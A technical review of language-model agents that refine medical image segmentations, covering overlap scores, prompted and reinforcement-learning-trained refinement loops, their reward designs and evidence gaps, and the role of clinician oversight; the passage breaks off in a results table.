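# Language-model agents that refine medical image segmentations: how they work, how they fail, and what clinical oversight would require

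## What these systems are and the case made for them

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to a given organ, tissue or lesion. The marks fall on pixels in a flat image such as an X-ray, and on voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, in a CT or MRI volume. Since late 2025, several research groups have begun using multimodal language models, which take images as well as text as input, to control segmentation software. The language model prompts a separate segmentation tool for an outline, inspects the result, directs corrections over several rounds and then stops. Much of the literature on these systems consists of preprints.

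### What segmentation is for

Outlining a structure on a scan makes it possible to measure it. With outlines of a tumour on two scans taken three months apart, a radiologist can compare the volumes to see whether the tumour has grown. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of a decade of methods, lists diagnosis, disease monitoring, treatment planning and the assessment of outcomes among the uses of segmentation. Automatic outlining also makes it possible to measure far more scans than anyone could by hand. The developers of TotalSegmentator, a program for CT scans, ran it on 4,004 examinations and charted how the volume and density of organs change with age.

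Radiotherapy depends most directly on outlines. About half of all cancer patients receive it at some point, and modern machines deliver the dose with millimetre precision, so the plan is only as good as its contours. Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of contour in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*. Organs at risk are the healthy structures that the beam should spare, and their edges mostly show on the scan. The gross tumour volume is the visible tumour, often with ambiguous edges. The clinical target volume is the region that doctors decide to treat. It does not show on the scan, so they infer it from the tumour's biology, lymphatic drainage, the stage of the disease and any earlier surgery. Specialists disagree about all three, most of all about the clinical target volume.

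### Masks and overlap scores

A segmentation system outputs a mask, the set of pixels or voxels it marks as belonging to the structure. In a test dataset, researchers score this mask against a reference mask drawn by an expert. A new patient in a clinic has no reference mask, so nobody can compute a score there.

Two scores dominate, and both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks):

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (size of reference + size of prediction)

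IoU (intersection over union) = overlap ÷ union

If the reference mask covers 100 pixels, the prediction covers 110, and the two share 80, the prediction has missed 20 pixels of the structure and included 30 outside it. Dice is 2 × 80 ÷ (100 + 110) = 160 ÷ 210, or 0.76. The union is 100 + 110 − 80 = 130 pixels, so IoU is 80 ÷ 130, or 0.62. For a single image, Dice = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so Dice is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial.

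Whether a Dice score is good depends on the structure being segmented. Xu and colleagues consider 0.95 excellent and 0.85 inferior for a large, well-defined object, but say 0.85 may be excellent for a structure as thin as the oesophagus.

### Four designs

Hospitals are most familiar with task-specific networks. Earlier commercial software used atlases, warping an expert's outlines on a reference patient to fit the new one. Neural networks then replaced this method in research, usually with an architecture called the U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the image into an abstract summary, its decoder expands the summary back to full resolution, and "skip connections" carry fine detail from encoder to decoder so that edges are placed accurately. Developers train the network on scans with reference masks for a fixed list of structures, after which it can turn a scan into a mask without instructions.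 TotalSegmentator is one such network, and outlines 104 anatomical structures with a mean Dice of 0.943. However, its list contains no tumour targets, and adding a structure to a task-specific network means collecting new annotations and training again. Buchner and colleagues find that most automatic contouring in radiotherapy is still built on U-Net variants.

A promptable tool segments whatever the user indicates, rather than being limited to a fixed list of structures. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) made this approach popular in 2023. The user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask. Many such tools also accept corrections, with positive clicks to add a region and negative clicks to remove one. Medical versions followed. MedSAM adapts SAM using more than 1.5 million medical image-mask pairs and needs a box on every slice of a volume. MedSAM2 treats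 the slices as frames of a video, so it can extend one prompt through the whole stack. nnInteractive works directly on the volume and also accepts scribbles and lassos.

This flexibility comes with lower accuracy on familiar organs. In one comparison on pelvic MRI that Buchner and colleagues cite, MedSAM without further training had Dice scores roughly 8 to 15 percentage points lower than a task-specific network, even on the bladder, rectum and prostate. In a multi-institution study of visible tumours at five body sites, the median Dice was 0.75 for nnInteractive, 0.70 for MedSAM2 and 0.54 for SAM 2, the general-purpose successor to SAM.

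Some newer tools, such as SAM 3, accept a short noun phrase in place of a click. This suits medicine in principle, since doctors name what they are looking for, but the choice of word can greatly affect the result. *MedSAM3* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested SAM 3, without medical training, on microscope images of tissue. The phrase "nuclei" gave a Dice score of 0, while "cell" gave 0.68 on the same images.

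With a promptable tool a person still has to say what to outline, in the tool's own terms. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *LISA*, wanted a system that could work from an indirect request, such as a request for the food in a photograph that is high in vitamin C. Their solution was to make a language model produce the mask itself. Language models write in tokens, units of text about the length of a word or less, and Lai and colleagues added one new token to the vocabulary with the meaning "a mask goes here". The steps are these:

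1. The model reads the image and the request and writes a reply that contains the new token.
2. The program takes the model's internal vector for that token, *h*, from the last layer and passes it through a small projection network, γ.
3. A separate vision network computes features of the image, *f*.
4. A decoder combines the two into a mask, *M* = *D*(γ(*h*), *f*).

Lai and colleagues trained the model's text and mask outputs together, with one penalty for wrong words and another for wrong pixels, so the vector came to encode both what to outline and where. On their own benchmark of everyday images, the smaller version of LISA reached a mean IoU of 0.44 on the validation set without training on any indirect requests. Training on 239 more examples raised the score to 0.53.

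Medical researchers took up the method quickly. *MedSIGHT* (2026) traces a line of work from LISA to MedPLIB. *Towards a Multimodal Large Language Model with Pixel-Level Insight for Biomedicine* (2024) introduced MedPLIB, which uses a medical variant of SAM as its decoder. *MIMO* (2025) puts the token after each structure that the reply names, so one sentence can carry several masks. In *CORE-Seg* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning before emitting the token, so the token's vector can draw on everything written before it. Gu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Pixels*, also feed features from the reasoning into the mask decoder. The method takes little compute because a single token starts the decoding, however large the mask. *Better, Stronger, Faster, and Broader* (2026) notes that each token typically yields only one mask, and that training a language model on pixel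 errors may weaken its general conversational ability.

LISA and its successors produce the mask in one pass, without returning it to the language model for inspection. An agent adds this inspection step. The language model and the segmentation tool remain separate programs. In each refinement round, the model sends the tool a prompt, the tool returns a mask, software overlays the mask on the scan, and the model uses the combined image to produce the next instruction. *MedSAM-Agent* (2026) allows three instructions (add a box, add a point, stop), and *IBISAgent* (2026) has the model write out clicks as a human annotator would make them. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026) names Taurus and nnInteractive Agent as other systems that inspect renderings and revise masks from external tools.

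The word "agent" has no settled definition. Liu and colleagues count LISA among the pioneering segmentation agents, although its language model does not check the mask. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a foundation model, which supplies abilities such as reading an image, from an agentic system, which organises those abilities into a workflow with a goal, tool calls and revision in response to feedback. It provisionally included 557 medical studies under a similar definition. Most of their evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert panels, and comparatively little came from working clinics.

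### Agent-in-the-loop and human-in-the-loop

The older phrase "human-in-the-loop" describes a process in which a person acts in every cycle. SAM's training data came from such a process, in which the model proposed masks and human annotators corrected them. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues described their system as "agent-in-the-loop". In the MedSAM-3 Agent, a general-purpose language model plans the steps, calls the segmentation tool and inspects each result. The cycle continues until the agent is "confident" that it has met the user's request or concludes that no valid mask exists. The user makes a request at the start and receives masks at the end, and no person takes part in between.

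*MISeg-Agent* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for CT that uses an agent but keeps the user involved in each cycle. It starts from a mask produced by an existing segmentation model. A second network, which receives only the scan and that mask, estimates where the mask has missed tissue and where it includes tissue it shouldn't. The software turns those estimates into candidate clicks and tests each one in nnInteractive. The user then chooses which clicks to apply, previews their combined effect and accepts or rejects the new mask. If the user accepts it, the system estimates the errors again, because the earlier estimates applied to the previous mask.

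Results from An and colleagues give a reason not to let the software apply its clicks automatically. Across 120 cases, the starting masks had a mean Dice score of 0.927. When the software applied every click it had generated, with no person choosing among them, the mean fell to 0.701. Screening the clicks first gave a mean of 0.892, still below that of the starting masks.

The two arrangements therefore differ in who judges each intermediate mask, and in either one a clinician may still review the final mask. Buchner and colleagues sketch a future system for clinical target volumes in which an agent looks up the treatment guideline, writes the prompt and obtains a contour. The radiation oncologist would then approve the contour or send it back with corrections in ordinary clinical language. The doctor would supervise and verify the segmentation software instead of operating it.

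### The argument for an agent that inspects and corrects

Supporters expect such agents to make imaging software more accurate and safer. Their argument has five premises, which are spread over several papers.

1. *Refinement improves the mask.* A first mask is a draft, and each correction brings it closer to the right outline. Human annotators already work like this, as *IBISAgent* points out, clicking to add and remove regions over several passes. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain they report for their agent to the same process of feedback and error correction.

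2. *The model can see when a mask is wrong.* An agent in clinical use has no reference mask, so its own inspection has to supply the signal for the next correction. The prompt in *MedSAM-Agent* tells the model that the mask appears as a semi-transparent green overlay, so that it can compare the mask with the anatomy underneath. Xu and colleagues describe a related use of a language model as a "quality gate": it works through medical knowledge, the shape of the mask and its anatomical plausibility before it accepts or rejects the result.

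3. *The components check one another.* The segmentation tool is good at finding edges, and the language model brings knowledge of anatomy and of the clinical question. Because their strengths differ, a mistake by one should stand out to the other. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, count the verification of evidence among the main purposes of agentic systems in radiology, alongside targeted inspection and analysis with specialised tools.

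4. *The agent's confidence shows when to defer.* Some scans will defeat the system, and it should hand those to a person. Xu and colleagues propose that low confidence should set off a new prompt automatically, and that maps of the tool's uncertainty should trigger either a new segmentation or human review. Ye and colleagues, too, describe agents that revise their conclusions and return uncertain decisions to human users.

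5. *A human reviewer catches the rest.* Whatever error survives the earlier steps meets a clinician before it affects a patient. Buchner and colleagues treat mandatory verification by a physician as a precondition for clinical use. Ye and colleagues ask for workflows in which clinicians can examine, challenge and override what the system concludes, and keep the final authority.

These premises depend on one another. Refinement requires recognition, because an agent that cannot distinguish a better mask from a worse one cannot guide its corrections or determine when to stop. Deferral also requires recognition if the agent's confidence comes from the same inspection that approved the mask. When the agent passes only low-confidence cases to a person, the reviewer can catch an error only if the agent flagged that case. If a clinician reviews every case instead, the fifth premise can hold without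 the fourth, but automation saves less time than intended.

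## Refinement loops built by prompting a general model

Developers can build a refinement agent without training its language model. They write a prompt that describes a few tools, give a general-purpose multimodal model the prompt, the image and the user's request, and run the tool call it returns. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent in an appendix, and MedSAM-3 Agent follows the same design.

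### SAM 3 Agent, step by step

SAM 3 looks for everything in an image that matches a short noun phrase. It scores each candidate object by multiplying two estimates: the probability that anything in the image matches the phrase, and the probability that this candidate matches if something does. It does not handle requests that need reasoning, such as finding the black object, held by a person in jeans, that keeps off the rain. In SAM 3 Agent, a language model turns this request into "black umbrella", sends the phrase to SAM 3 and chooses among the returned masks.

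The language model can call four tools:

- *Segment phrase* sends a noun phrase to SAM 3, which returns a mask for every match. The call also deletes all earlier masks.
- *Examine each mask* displays the current masks one at a time, and the language model accepts or rejects each one. This helps when masks are small or overlap.
- *Select masks and return* ends the run. The model lists the numbers of the masks that make up its answer, and it can choose only from the most recent image.
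- *Report no mask* ends the run with the verdict that nothing in the image fits the request. The instructions reserve it for cases where the model is "absolutely sure".

After a segmentation or an examination, the software draws the remaining masks on the original image in different colours and numbers them from highest to lowest SAM 3 confidence. The image that the language model judges therefore includes SAM 3's ranking. The software also provides a text message describing what changed, such as how many masks the phrase produced or how many the examination removed.

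In one published run, the user asked for "the stronger Mario" on a banner of pixel-art characters. SAM 3 found nothing for "stronger Mario" or then for "Mario". Each time, the software prompted the model to try a different and perhaps more general phrase. "Pixel character" then produced four masks, and the model selected mask 2 and stopped.

Hard requests can take as many as 60 steps. Each step adds an image to the language model's input, which soon becomes too long for the model to use well. The software therefore removes everything between the original request and the latest segmentation call, except a list of the phrases already tried. The model cannot compare the current mask with earlier ones because they are no longer in its input.

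None of the four tools lets the agent add or remove regions of a mask, as a human annotator would. SAM 3 accepts clicks and boxes, but this agent can send it only a phrase. If "liver" returns a mask that leaks into the stomach, the agent can try other words or reject the mask, but it cannot erase the leak.

Selection can also fail after a successful search. In the umbrella example, the agent found the right phrase and SAM 3 returned masks for it, but the agent picked the wrong mask. Carion and colleagues attribute this to a visual reasoning error by the language model.

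A "no mask" result matters more in medicine than in everyday photographs because many scans contain no lesion. Carion and colleagues observe that their agent can reject requests that match nothing in the image. However, the instruction to try a more general phrase could prevent a correct rejection on a healthy scan. After "tumour" correctly returns nothing, a vaguer phrase such as "dark region" may return a mask that the agent then accepts.

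The agent performs well on photographs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, it reached a mean IoU of 0.770 on the validation set of the benchmark built for LISA, without training on such requests. The best version of LISA, which was trained on them, reached 0.650. The agent's score fell to 0.622 with a much smaller language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and the same segmentation tool. These comparisons do not vary the number of rounds, so they do not show how much the inspection improves on the result of a single well-chosen phrase.

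### MedSAM-3 Agent and its one experiment

Plain SAM 3 is a poor tool for a medical agent. When Liu and colleagues prompted it to segment the liver on CT scans, it often outlined the lungs, and when they prompted it for the lesion in skin photographs, it often marked the surrounding skin. They kept the agent's loop but replaced SAM 3 with MedSAM-3, a version they fine-tuned on medical images. They froze the image and text encoders and trained the rest of the detector on four datasets: breast ultrasound, retinal photographs, skin lesions and bowel polyps. They described each target in at most three words, such as "breast tumor".

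They trained MedSAM-3 in two forms. One receives only the phrase, and the other also receives a box around the target. For the agent experiment, Gemini 3 Pro controlled the tool for three rounds on the test images of BUSI, a public set of 780 breast ultrasound images. Liu and colleagues report these Dice scores on BUSI:

| System | Prompt | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM-3 | Phrase | 0.2674 |
| U-Net | None needed | 0.7618 |
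| MedSAM-3 | Phrase and box | 0.7772 |
| UNet 3+, a later U-Net variant | None needed | 0.7782 |
| MedSAM-3 Agent | Not specified | 0.8064 |

The main gain is from 0.7772 to 0.8064, or about 0.03. The lower score already relied on a box that Liu and colleagues drew from the reference mask, which no clinic would have. The box gives the tumour's location and extent, and without it MedSAM-3 scored 0.2674. Even with the box, MedSAM-3 only matched UNet 3+, a task-specific network that finds the tumour without a prompt.

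How to interpret the gain depends on what the agent passed to MedSAM-3, which Liu and colleagues do not specify. If the agent also had the reference box, the comparison isolates the effect of the loop, but neither score comes from a system that a hospital could run. If the agent worked from phrases alone, it raised the score from 0.2674 to 0.8064, which would be a far larger gain than Liu and colleagues claim, and a surprising one, since MedSAM-3 handles bare phrases badly. If Gemini 3 Pro drew its own boxes, the gain combines its ability to find tumours with any benefit from inspecting the masks.

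The statistical evidence is also thin. Liu and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their results table gives one mean per system, with no confidence interval or repeated runs. When a dataset has no official split, they hold back a fifth of the images for testing, which would be 156 images for BUSI. If Dice had a standard deviation of 0.25 between images, a value assumed here for illustration, the standard error of each mean would be 0.25 ÷ √156, or 0.02, which is not much smaller than the gain. Comparing the two systems image by image could give a more precise estimate, but that requires the individual scores.

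Reporting a score after each round would also help. With only the final score, a reader cannot tell whether the second and third rounds improved the masks or whether all of the gain came from the agent's first prompt. Further correction can also lower Dice, as it did in the MISeg-Agent experiment.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent is less effective when the tool's initial mask is on the wrong structure. A loop with this weakness helps more with masks that are nearly right than with the gross errors that a safety check most needs to catch.

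The result also comes from one pairing of language model and tool. Scores on LISA's benchmark show how much the choice of language model can matter, and general models have done poorly at steering MedSAM2 when they weren't trained for the task. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with a newer model could therefore raise or lower the BUSI score.

### IR-SIS: grading the mask with boxes

Lou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Iterative Refinement for Surgical Image Segmentation with Foundation Models*, take the final judgement away from the language model and give it to a formula. Their system, IR-SIS, outlines surgical instruments in images from inside the body. It works as follows:

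1. A version of SAM 3 that Lou and colleagues trained on surgical images produces a first mask from the user's description, which can be as general as "surgical instrument" or as specific as "bipolar forceps".
2. A multimodal language model looks at the image, without the mask, and draws a box around every instrument it finds.
3. The software calculates how much of the boxes the mask covers.
4. If coverage is high enough, the software removes specks, fills small holes and stops. If it is too low, the software sends the poorly covered boxes to SAM 3 as new prompts, keeps the good parts of the old mask and returns to step 3, up to a maximum number of rounds.

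Two scores decide whether a mask passes. With *M* for the mask and *b* for a box, they are:

Coverage = |*M* ∩ all boxes| ÷ |all boxes|

Overlap = |*M* ∩ *b* of the target| ÷ |*b* of the target|

Both scores must exceed thresholds that Lou and colleagues tuned on validation data. Each score divides by the area of a box, so filling the box raises the score and spilling outside it carries no penalty. For example, a thin instrument might lie diagonally across a box of 10,000 pixels and occupy 2,000 of them. A perfect mask would have an overlap of 0.2, while a mask that fills the box would have an overlap of 1, even though its IoU with the instrument is 0.2. A mask covering the entire image would also score 1 on both measures. The test can detect masks that miss part of an instrument, but it can't detect masks that are too large, whatever thresholds are chosen.

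Coverage has another problem when the user asks for one instrument among several. The boxes surround all of them, so a correct mask of a single instrument leaves most of the boxed area empty. Conversely, if the language model overlooks an instrument, it has no box, and a mask that also omits it is not penalized.

IR-SIS provides the clearest comparison between a tool with and without an added correction step. On Kvasir-Instrument, a set of endoscopy images from the digestive tract not used in training, the surgical version of SAM 3 alone had a mean IoU of 0.711. The full system, which uses the same tool, reached 0.780 with Qwen2.5-VL as the language model and 0.789 with the newer Qwen3-VL, both with 32 billion parameters. But the full system adds boxes and a clean-up step as well as repetition, so a single new attempt with a box might account for much of the gain.

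On EndoVis2018, a robotic surgery benchmark, Lou and colleagues report a mean IoU across instrument types of 0.729 for IR-SIS. The best earlier system in their comparison, TP-SIS, scored 0.655. However, IR-SIS did much worse on the large needle driver, scoring 0.497 against 0.789 for the higher-resolution version of TP-SIS. The comparison does not include the surgical version of SAM 3 alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the loop from the effect of training.

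IR-SIS also lets a clinician intervene in any round by drawing a box, rewording the description or supplying an annotated example. This input overrides the automatic assessment. Lou and colleagues say that this feedback improves accuracy beyond what the language model achieves, but they support this with example images and give no scores. The experiment does not show how much a clinician improves accuracy or how many interventions that takes.

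### UltraSAM3: rewriting the request and stopping there

A language model can help a segmentation tool without inspecting a mask. In *UltraSAM3*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained all of SAM 3's components on 112,634 ultrasound images from 37 public datasets. Their agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write prompts for the resulting model. It receives the image, the user's request, the organ and a list of possible targets, then picks a target from the list and writes a short prompt. For example, it reduces a long sentence about a suspicious tumour region to "breast lesion". UltraSAM3 then produces candidate masks, and the software keeps the one with the highest confidence score, without further input from the language model.

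This single rewrite raised the mean Dice by 0.161 compared with giving UltraSAM3 the long request directly, in a test on 50 images from each dataset. Several features of the set-up favour the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the long requests from the name of the correct target, so the agent was recovering that name from text produced by the same model. The agent also knew the organ and had a list of targets to choose from. UltraSAM3 had been trained on short phrases, but the comparison gave it long ones. A user who typed "breast lesion" might do just as well as the agent.

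Rewording a prompt can greatly change the mask even without inspection or correction, so a gain from an agent may not come from its refinement loop. Testing whether the loop helps requires a comparison in which the language model writes the best prompt it can and then stops. The BUSI experiment with MedSAM-3 Agent has no such comparison.

The UltraSAM3 paper also reports scores on BUSI, but they are hard to compare with scores from other papers. With text prompts alone, UltraSAM3 had a Dice score of 0.657. BiomedParse, an earlier text-prompted model, scored 0.867, which is higher than MedSAM-3 Agent's 0.806. Plain SAM 3 scored 0.408 in the same comparison, but Liu and colleagues gave it 0 on BUSI with a text prompt. A difference that large for the same model on the same public dataset suggests that the two groups ran different tests. They may have used different phrases or test images, or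 scored healthy scans differently. When the reference and predicted masks are both empty, Dice is 0 ÷ 0, so each group has to decide what to record. BiomedParse's higher score is a reason to test it beside the agent under the same conditions, but does not show that it would score higher there.

### SAM3-I: one pass with the instruction built in

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAM3-I* that the agent's loop is the wrong place to interpret an instruction. The language model has to reduce what it understands to a noun phrase for SAM 3, and the phrase may lose the detail that identified the target. In one of their examples, the user asks for the black pipe with a chrome tip on a motorcycle, and SAM 3 Agent returns the whole motorcycle. Another round of selection cannot fix this if no candidate mask contains only the pipe.

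SAM3-I leaves the original SAM 3 unchanged and adds small trainable layers, called adapters, to its text encoder and detector. One set of adapters learns instructions that name the object and add details such as colour or position. A second set builds on the first to handle instructions that describe the object by its function or surroundings without naming it. In the last stage of training, an added penalty makes the representations of the two kinds of instruction more similar when they refer to the same object, so that both lead to the same mask. After training, the system produces the mask from the full instruction in one pass.

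Li and colleagues compared SAM3-I with SAM 3 Agent, which used a small language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and at most three rounds of checking. On instructions that name the object, SAM3-I had a mean IoU of 0.597 and the agent 0.284. On instructions that leave out the name, the scores were 0.490 and 0.264. The agent had particular trouble when a naming instruction referred to only some of several similar objects, scoring 0.149 against 0.489 for SAM3-I. A request to outline two of five nodules would have the same form, although they tested only everyday photographs.

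The comparison overstates the advantage of a single pass. SAM3-I was trained on data from the same collection as the test, and the agent was not. The agent also used a small language model and was limited to three rounds, while Carion and colleagues found that hard requests took up to 60 steps and got their best scores on LISA's benchmark with much larger models. SAM3-I still led on two established benchmarks, but by less, scoring 0.763 to the agent's 0.711 on RefCOCO and 0.736 to 0.650 on Ref-ZOM. A loop is therefore not always the more accurate way to follow a complicated instruction.

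### What the loop costs

The five designs differ widely in how often they call a language model:

| System | Language model | Calls per image | Does the language model receive the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 Agent | Interchangeable | At least one per step, for up to 60 steps | Yes |
| MedSAM-3 Agent | Gemini 3 Pro | Three rounds | Yes |
| IR-SIS | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | One, to draw boxes | No |
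| UltraSAM3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One, to shorten the request | No |
| SAM3-I | None | None | Not applicable |

Most of the delay in a long run probably comes from the language model, which has to read a new image and write out its reasoning at each step. The segmentation tool adds little, since SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds on a current data-centre processor for an image with more than 100 objects. Li and colleagues compare the systems by size, giving 1.1 billion parameters for SAM3-I and 8.8 billion for the agent they tested. Size is only a rough guide to the computation required, because the agent also runs its larger model repeatedly.

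Single-pass systems need large training datasets before anyone can use them. SAM3-I needed about 850,000 instructions matched to masks, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues needed more than 100,000 annotated ultrasound images. Developers of a prompted agent don't have to train a language model to control the segmentation tool, and they can replace the model when a better one appears. They still need a medical segmentation tool, though, and Liu and colleagues had to train MedSAM-3 before their agent had a usable mask to inspect.

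## Refinement loops trained with reinforcement learning

A general-purpose language model can choose text prompts for SAM 3 without extra training, but it is poor at placing clicks and boxes on a scan. *MedSAM-Agent* tested three such models by having them control MedSAM2. On BTCV, a set of abdominal CT scans, the Dice scores were 0.122 for GPT-4o, 0.117 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.130 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On PolypGen, a set of endoscopy images of bowel polyps, they were much higher, at 0.549, 0.389 and 0.669 respectively. Endoscopy images are colour photographs, which probably look more like the models' training images than grey CT slices do.

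*IBISAgent* reports a similar failure on tumours. When GPT-4o chose the prompts for MedSAM2, the mean IoU was 0.072 on a private set of 1,000 images from three medical centres. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither experiment shows how well the strongest current models would do.

Asking a model for corrections can make a mask worse if the model hasn't been trained to refine masks. *SAM-Veteran* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on everyday photographs. Qwen2.5-VL drew a box, SAM 2 produced a mask from it, and Qwen2.5-VL then placed clicks to correct the mask. One round of corrections lowered IoU by 0.02 to 0.03 on all four test sets charted in the paper.

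Training can teach a model to use the tool. In *SegAgent*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on click sequences that resemble those of human annotators. MedSAM-Agent and IBISAgent apply this idea to medical images and add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and a program rewards the results.

### The loop as a sequence of decisions

In *MedSAM-Agent*, the language model receives an image *I* and a description of the target *P*. Each run then has these parts:

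- An *action*, *a*, is a box, a positive or negative click, or an instruction to stop.
- An *observation*, *o*, is the tool's new mask, shown as a green overlay.
- The *state*, *s*, is the history so far: *s*ₜ = {(*a*₀, *o*₀), …, (*a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)}.
- The *policy*, π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *I*, *P*), is the probability that the model gives to each possible next action. Training changes these probabilities.

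A run ends when the model ends it or after five turns. The history stays in the model's input, so the model can compare the latest mask with earlier ones, which SAM 3 Agent cannot do. However, the model has no action for returning to an earlier mask, so the system outputs the most recent one when it stops, even if the previous one was better.

MedSAM-Agent and IBISAgent both work on 2D images. They process each slice of a CT or MRI volume separately, without information from the slices above and below it.

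### Turning finished masks into click sequences

Public datasets contain finished masks but not the clicks that produced them. Hiring annotators to redo the work would be expensive, so both groups simulate an annotator who can see the reference mask. The simulator in *MedSAM-Agent* works as follows:

1. It draws a box around the reference mask, moved by up to 5 pixels at random to imitate human imprecision. In another version, it clicks near the centre of the reference mask instead.
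2. The segmentation tool returns a mask, and the simulator compares it with the reference mask to find missed tissue and wrongly included tissue.
3. The simulator takes whichever error covers more pixels and clicks at the point deepest inside it. The click is positive for missed tissue and negative for extra tissue.
4. It keeps the click only if IoU rises by more than 0.04. Otherwise it tries other points, up to five times, and then ends the sequence.
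5. After at most five corrections, it discards the whole sequence if the final IoU is below 0.7.

For a mask that misses 20 pixels and includes 30 extra ones, the simulator would place a negative click in the extra region.

With MedSAM2 as the tool, the simulator made 334,616 sequences that started with a box and the same number that started with a click. The final filter kept 78% of the box sequences and 56% of the click sequences, or 449,133 in total. In the rest, the tool did poorly even though the simulator had the correct mask. The filter therefore removes many of the hardest images from this stage of training. Every correction in the remaining sequences improves the mask, so they contain no examples of recovering from a bad click.

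The simulator in *IBISAgent* uses only clicks and stops when IoU reaches 0.95 or after 20 steps. After filtering, its sequences average 8.69 steps.

Both systems begin with supervised training on these sequences. The model reads the image and the history, predicts the simulator's next action one token at a time, and is penalized for giving the correct token a low probability. The simulator calculated each click from the reference mask, but the model must predict the same click from the scan and the overlay.

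### Rewarding whole runs

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions instead of copying the simulator. Both groups use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same image. *MedSAM-Agent* applies it in four steps:

1. The model segments the image eight times, with some randomness in its choices so that the runs differ.
2. A program compares the masks with the reference mask and gives each run a reward, *R*.
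3. The program converts each reward into an advantage: *A* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

Every action in a run gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a good click less likely if the run as a whole scored poorly, and the model needs many runs to learn which actions help.

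The reward has five terms:

- *Format* gives 0.5 for using the tool and 0.5 for ending the run with a stop.
- *Quality* is the average of the final mask's IoU and Dice.
- *Improvement* adds up every rise in IoU from one mask to the next and ignores the falls.
- *Overshoot* is the highest IoU in the run minus the final IoU.
- *Cost* grows with the number of steps.

The program combines them like this:

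*R* = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × (quality + 0.1 × improvement − overshoot − 0.01 × cost)

It limits the part in brackets to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a run produces three masks with IoU 0.50, 0.70 and 0.66, then stops. The improvement bonus is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, because the later fall counts as zero. The overshoot penalty is 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04. An IoU of 0.66 corresponds to a Dice of 0.795, so quality is 0.728. If each mask counts as one unit, the part in brackets is 0.728 + 0.020 − 0.040 − 0.030 = 0.678, and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.678 = 0.742.

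The reward would have been 0.809 if the model had stopped after the second mask. The last click reduced the part in brackets by 0.084, of which 0.034 came from lower quality, 0.040 from the overshoot penalty and 0.010 from the extra step. The overshoot penalty therefore more than doubled the deduction for lower quality. If a group contained only these two runs, the shorter one would have an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, so training would favour the shorter run.

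The improvement bonus can also reward a bad start. Suppose one run reaches an IoU of 0.80 with its first box, while a second run starts at 0.30 and reaches 0.80 with its second action. The second run gains 0.05 from the bonus and loses only 0.01 for the extra step, even though its final mask is no better. The model does not seem to have exploited this much. Training without the bonus lowered the average number of turns only from 2.11 to 2.08, while Dice fell from 0.794 to 0.772.

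### Learning when to stop

During training, the program can calculate IoU against a reference mask after each click and penalise the model for continuing past the best mask. This overshoot penalty is meant to teach the model to recognise a finished mask, because in clinical use there is no reference mask and the model has to decide when to stop from the overlay alone.

The penalty had a small effect. Without it, Dice fell from 0.794 to 0.785, and the average run lengthened from 2.11 to 2.24 turns. *MedSAM-Agent* takes this as evidence that the penalty helps the agent stop at the best time. But a model that always stopped after two turns would have a similar average, even if some images needed more or fewer turns. The share of runs in which the final mask was also the best one would more directly measure whether the agent stops at the right time.

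An average of 2.11 turns also leaves little room for refinement. A typical run has one correction after the initial prompt, or none if the stop instruction counts as a turn.

Du and colleagues studied stopping more directly, using everyday photographs. Their model draws a box, SAM 2 returns a mask, and the model then either gives correction points or answers that none are needed. They collected about 600 masks that were good enough and 700 that needed correction, judged against reference masks. They rewarded the model for stopping on a good mask and for correcting a bad one.

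Despite that reward, a model trained on drawing boxes and on this task never stopped, even when the mask was perfect. Du and colleagues suspected that it had seen too few images with masks drawn on them to interpret the overlay. They added an exercise in which they damaged reference masks by adding or cutting out random polygons, then rewarded the model for pointing to the damage and for reporting when a kind of damage was absent. After this exercise, the model began to stop on its own.

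Stopping saved time but hardly changed accuracy. Average IoU across five benchmarks was 0.721 without the exercise and 0.722 with it. On one benchmark, the finished system called the language model an average of 2.08 times per image, while SegAgent always made seven calls.

GRPO also makes stopping hard to learn, because it can only compare the actions that appear in a group. If no attempt stops, the model gets no information about whether stopping would have earned more. Early in training, Du and colleagues therefore drew extra attempts, aiming for groups that included a stop, a positive point, a negative point and both kinds of point together.

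The system allows at most three rounds of correction. On a benchmark of requests that need reasoning, the model accepted 80.5% of the masks within that limit. The system returned the rest even though the model had not accepted them. A medical system could send such cases to a person instead of returning them as finished.

The trained model still misread the overlay in some cases. Du and colleagues show it confusing green objects with the green mask and, in one case, taking the mask for part of a person's clothing.

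### What each stage of training added

*MedSAM-Agent* compares versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with MedSAM2 as the tool:

| Training | Dice | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 4.34 |
| Supervised, sequences of clicks only | 0.719 | 2.94 |
| Supervised, sequences starting with a box | 0.745 | 2.06 |
| Supervised, both kinds of sequence | 0.769 | 2.35 |
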